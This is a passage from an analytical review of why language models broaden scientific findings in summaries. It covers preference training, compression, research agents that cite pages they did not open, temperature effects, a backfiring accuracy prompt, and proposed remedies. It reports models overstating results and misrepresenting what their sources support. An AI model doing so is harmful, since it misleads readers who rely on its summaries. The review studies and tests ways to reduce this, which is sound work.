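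Models also still sound uncertain. *Saying More Than They Know* found that model-written essays had twice the density of vague hesitancy (phrases that sound uncertain without pointing to any evidence) as human-written ones. But the models had been prompted to engage honestly with uncertainty and the human writers had not, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effects of training.

Peters and Chin-Yee also mention "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses an old skill while learning new ones. This seems a less likely cause of broadening in summaries, because the models still had the skill. When Zorcic and colleagues listed the details they wanted from clinical trials, the models supplied most of them.

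Some developers release open models both before and after preference training. Researchers could give both versions the same abstracts, with a few worked examples so that the earlier version can do the task, and compare how many limits each keeps. They could also test the premise about raters by showing people pairs of equally long summaries, where only one keeps the dose and duration, and asking which they prefer.

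### Compression

A summary has to leave something out, and a dose or follow-up period may seem more expendable than the main result. If this explains the broadening, shorter summaries should omit more of these qualifiers, and a paraphrase as long as the original should omit few.

Compression can't explain the change from "was" to "is", which saves no space. Models also strengthen claims when they don't need to shorten anything, as Qwen3 8B did when it paraphrased the radiologist's report. Nor does compression explain the results for long research reports well. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Gemini Deep Research had the worst scores although it wrote the longest reports, typically 4,700 to 5,100 words. QUEST had some of the least source text to condense, yet more than half of its conclusions needed a material correction. Within each system, longer reports scored slightly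 worse (a correlation of 0.12).

Compression more plausibly explains the loss of numbers and conditions, though where a paper states its limits may also matter. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* reports that models favoured material from earlier in the prompt in 10.12% of cases. If they do the same with full articles, limits that appear only near the end of the discussion section would be the most likely to be left out.

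Researchers could ask for summaries of 50, 100, 200 and 400 words, add a full-length paraphrase for comparison, and move the limits on a finding, such as durations and doses, to the start of the source in half the cases. If models drop these limits because the summaries are short, the limits should reappear in longer ones. Changes of tense would probably remain.

### Incomplete reading

Research agents often cite pages they haven't opened. On the largest set of questions in the smoothing study, GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the documents it cited. For the rest, it relied on search snippets with a median length of about 585 characters. An agent that relies on snippets may never see the limits stated in the body of a paper. Claude Sonnet 5 fetched only 2% of its cited pages in full, but its search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so the researchers couldn't tell how much it had read.

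Incomplete reading can't explain the broadening of single abstracts, because those models were given the whole abstract. Opening the cited pages isn't enough to prevent errors either. On the same questions, QUEST visited 74% of the pages it cited, and 55% of its conclusions still needed a material correction. But QUEST doesn't receive the page itself. A separate model reads the page and returns an extract that matches what QUEST was searching for, and that extract could easily omit a limit on the finding.

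Singha Roy and colleagues tested this explanation directly. They had Luna and Sonnet 5 answer 61 questions again, this time with search turned off and the full text of the documents that each had originally cited in the prompt. They also tried adding instructions, with and without the documents. The instructions told the model to:

- state the conditions in which a result was shown, and not generalize beyond them
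- report disagreements between sources
- not combine separate findings into a stronger conclusion
- avoid conclusive language unless the sources clearly support it.

The table gives the share of conclusions that needed a material correction.

| What the model had | GPT Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
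| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

For Sonnet 5, the instructions alone cut the share by 17 percentage points, the documents alone by 10, and both together by 36. For Luna, the cuts were 4, 6 and 17 points respectively. Research agents therefore omit limits partly because they lack the full text, but a model that has it still omits many unless the prompt asks for them.

The improved reports usually kept their main message. One of Luna's reports recommended a layered system for sharing medical data between hospitals. With the documents and instructions, Luna recommended the same system but added that the sources didn't show the system would remove the technical or legal barriers, and the score improved from 3 to 1. Combining the documents and instructions didn't always work best. In a comparison of two papers on training models to reason, Luna's report with the documents alone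 noted that the papers' test results weren't directly comparable, and it scored 1. With the instructions added, the report called one paper "more explanatory" and scored 3.

With both changes, however, reports were 1.3 to 1.4 times as long and reached about a tenth fewer main conclusions. SmoothScore penalises only overstatement, so a report that understates strong evidence could still get a perfect score. The instructions also cover much the same faults as the scoring rules, and GPT-5 was again the judge, so some of the gain may come from matching the judge's criteria. People haven't yet rated these reports for readability or excessive caution.

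### Does a temperature of zero help?

Peters and Chin-Yee estimate that the odds of a generalized summary were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7. Given their standard error, the reduction could be anywhere from about 50% to 88%. A 76% reduction in the odds would take a model from 50 generalized summaries in 100 to about 19, but would take a model with 89 in 100 only down to about 66.

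The temperature result doesn't apply to every model in the study. The researchers collected 400 summaries at temperature zero, all through programming interfaces, so only GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, the two LLaMA models and Claude 2 could have been included. The published counts for all five come from a temperature of 0.7, and a single odds ratio doesn't show how any one model responded to the change.

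There is a good reason to expect models to respond differently. If a model gives a word a probability of *p* at a temperature of 1, then at another temperature *T*:

`probability ∝ p^(1/T)`

Suppose a model gives "was" a probability of 60% and "is" a probability of 40%. At a temperature of 0.7 it writes "is" 36% of the time, and at zero it never does. Because a single present-tense result makes a summary count as generalized, five independent choices like this would produce a generalized summary 89% of the time at 0.7. Lowering the temperature to zero could therefore greatly reduce generalized summaries even if the model only slightly favors "was".

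If the probabilities are reversed, so that "is" is the more likely word, the model writes "is" 64% of the time at a temperature of 0.7 and every time at zero. A temperature of zero strengthens whichever wording is already more likely, so it could worsen the problem in a model that strongly tends towards generics. Programmers can check this easily by running their own model on the same abstracts at several temperatures.

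### Why did asking for accuracy backfire?

Peters and Chin-Yee tested two other prompts besides the simple one. In the step-by-step prompt, they told the model to "take a deep breath" and work through the problem in steps, wording that had improved accuracy in earlier research. In the accuracy prompt, they told it to "stay faithful to the source material" and "not introduce any inaccuracies", according to Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries ‘exaggerate findings’, study warns*.

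Across the models, the accuracy prompt nearly doubled the odds of a generalized summary compared with the simple prompt (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The step-by-step prompt made no significant difference overall. This table shows the share of restricted abstracts that each model broadened, out of 92 for the two older models and 80 for the others.

| Model | Simple | Step by step | Accuracy |
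|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25% | 25% | 36% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 45% | 42% | 51% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 60% | 73% | 76% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 71% | 91% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 64% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 33% | 10% |

The average odds ratio combines models that responded very differently to the accuracy prompt. With the prompt, the number of abstracts that DeepSeek broadened rose from 29 to 67, far more than chance would explain. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number fell from 14 to 8, which could be due to chance.

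Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies in a prompt might make a model produce them through an "ironic rebound", just as people who try not to think of a pink elephant often think of it more. They say this still needs testing and warn against treating models as if they were people.

Several results count against a rebound. The step-by-step prompt didn't warn about inaccuracies, but it also raised broadening in DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A rebound should increase errors in both directions, but in the five models other than Claude, the accuracy prompt raised the total number of broadened abstracts from 212 to 281 and reduced the number of narrowed ones from 25 to 7. Singha Roy and colleagues' results are harder still to reconcile with a rebound. Their instructions named the unwanted behaviour much more directly than the accuracy prompt did, telling models not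 to generalize or use conclusive language, and the models overstated less.

Longer output is a simpler explanation, because a summary with more claims has more chances to include a generalized one. Extra claims would make broadening more common and narrowing rarer, which is what happened. Peters and Chin-Yee describe their prompts as asking for "systematic, detailed, and faithful" summaries, so some of the prompts may well have produced longer texts. The analysis doesn't adjust for length.

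The models may also have explained more. With the accuracy prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo added a recommendation to 7 abstracts instead of 3, and GPT-4 Turbo to 10 instead of 5. The backfire in these two models was not a rise in the number of findings turned into generics. GPT-3.5 Turbo introduced new generics in 31 cases with either prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo did so in 47 cases with the accuracy prompt instead of 51.

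A third possibility is that models take "accurate" to mean "true" and keep a broader claim because they rate it as true, much as they did when judging generics in Abassy and colleagues' study.

Researchers could separate these explanations by fixing summary length and testing "stay faithful to the source" and "do not introduce inaccuracies" in separate prompts. If a rebound is responsible, only the prompt that mentions inaccuracies should produce more errors. If the difference between prompts disappears at a fixed length, length was probably responsible. The effect may also have faded in newer models. Grawitch didn't reliably reproduce the broadening with any of the three prompts, though that informal test used only one paper.

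### Proposed remedies

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend instructing models to report results in the past tense, and Utrecht University repeats the advice. Developers could add such instructions through "shadow prompting", in which software changes a user's request before the model receives it. Nobody has published a test of this on research summaries. The instructions would almost certainly improve the models' scores on Peters and Chin-Yee's measure, but they wouldn't necessarily restore other limits on the findings.

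A strict past-tense rule would also narrow claims that should be general. It may be acceptable for a clinical trial, but "sound waves carried gravitational mass" would be a strange way to report a result in theoretical physics. An instruction to keep the source's tense would avoid this problem, though it too is untested.

Starting a claim with "this study suggests" wouldn't narrow its scope, as LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary about enoxaparin shows. Most people in the survey of readers chose this wording, but it could do harm if it attributes to researchers a conclusion they didn't draw.

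Requiring a model to state the population and the effect size is more promising. Zorcic and colleagues tested part of this approach. Their longer prompt restored many missing details, but they didn't check whether it also narrowed the conclusions. Including these details can add little length. For the dulaglutide trial, a model could write: "In 154 patients aged 10 to under 18 with type 2 diabetes, 51% reached the blood-sugar target on dulaglutide after 26 weeks, against 14% on placebo." That is only eight words longer than LLaMA's claim that the drug is "effective and safe". A trial with several outcomes would need more space, and some readers may find the numbers harder to follow.

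Anyone who tests such prompts needs to measure scope directly. Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, tried seven prompting methods with six models on eight abstracts about yeast biotechnology. Some of the methods brought the summaries' wording closer to the abstracts', but overlap in wording is a poor guide to scope. Changing "was" to "is" or deleting "within 90 days" can broaden a claim while altering only a few words.

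Software can also check a draft for overclaiming before anyone reads it. The 12 patterns in Lin and Yeh's system include several of the changes that matter here:

| Pattern | Example of text to flag |
|---|---|
| Claim goes beyond the study population | "All patients with cancer should", after a study of one type of breast cancer |
| Claim goes beyond the follow-up period | "Long-term survival benefit", from 12 months of data |
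| Claim covers an outcome that nobody measured | a conclusion about safety, from data on efficacy only |
| Claim compares treatments that the study didn't compare | "Superior to standard chemotherapy" |

None of the 12 patterns targets a plain generic such as "dulaglutide lowers blood sugar", so a summary containing one could pass the check. The list also flags words such as "first" and "best" when they appear without a citation, which may produce false alarms. Another safeguard in Lin and Yeh's software may be more useful. It takes effect sizes directly from the statistical analysis files, so the model doesn't have to reproduce them from memory. A summarising tool could do the same with a trial's population, comparator and duration, and leave the model to write only the words around them.

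Peters and Chin-Yee suggest using Claude or older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but an older model may make other mistakes that a newer one would avoid. Someone choosing a model now would learn more by testing the current candidates on a few dozen abstracts and checking which limits each one keeps.
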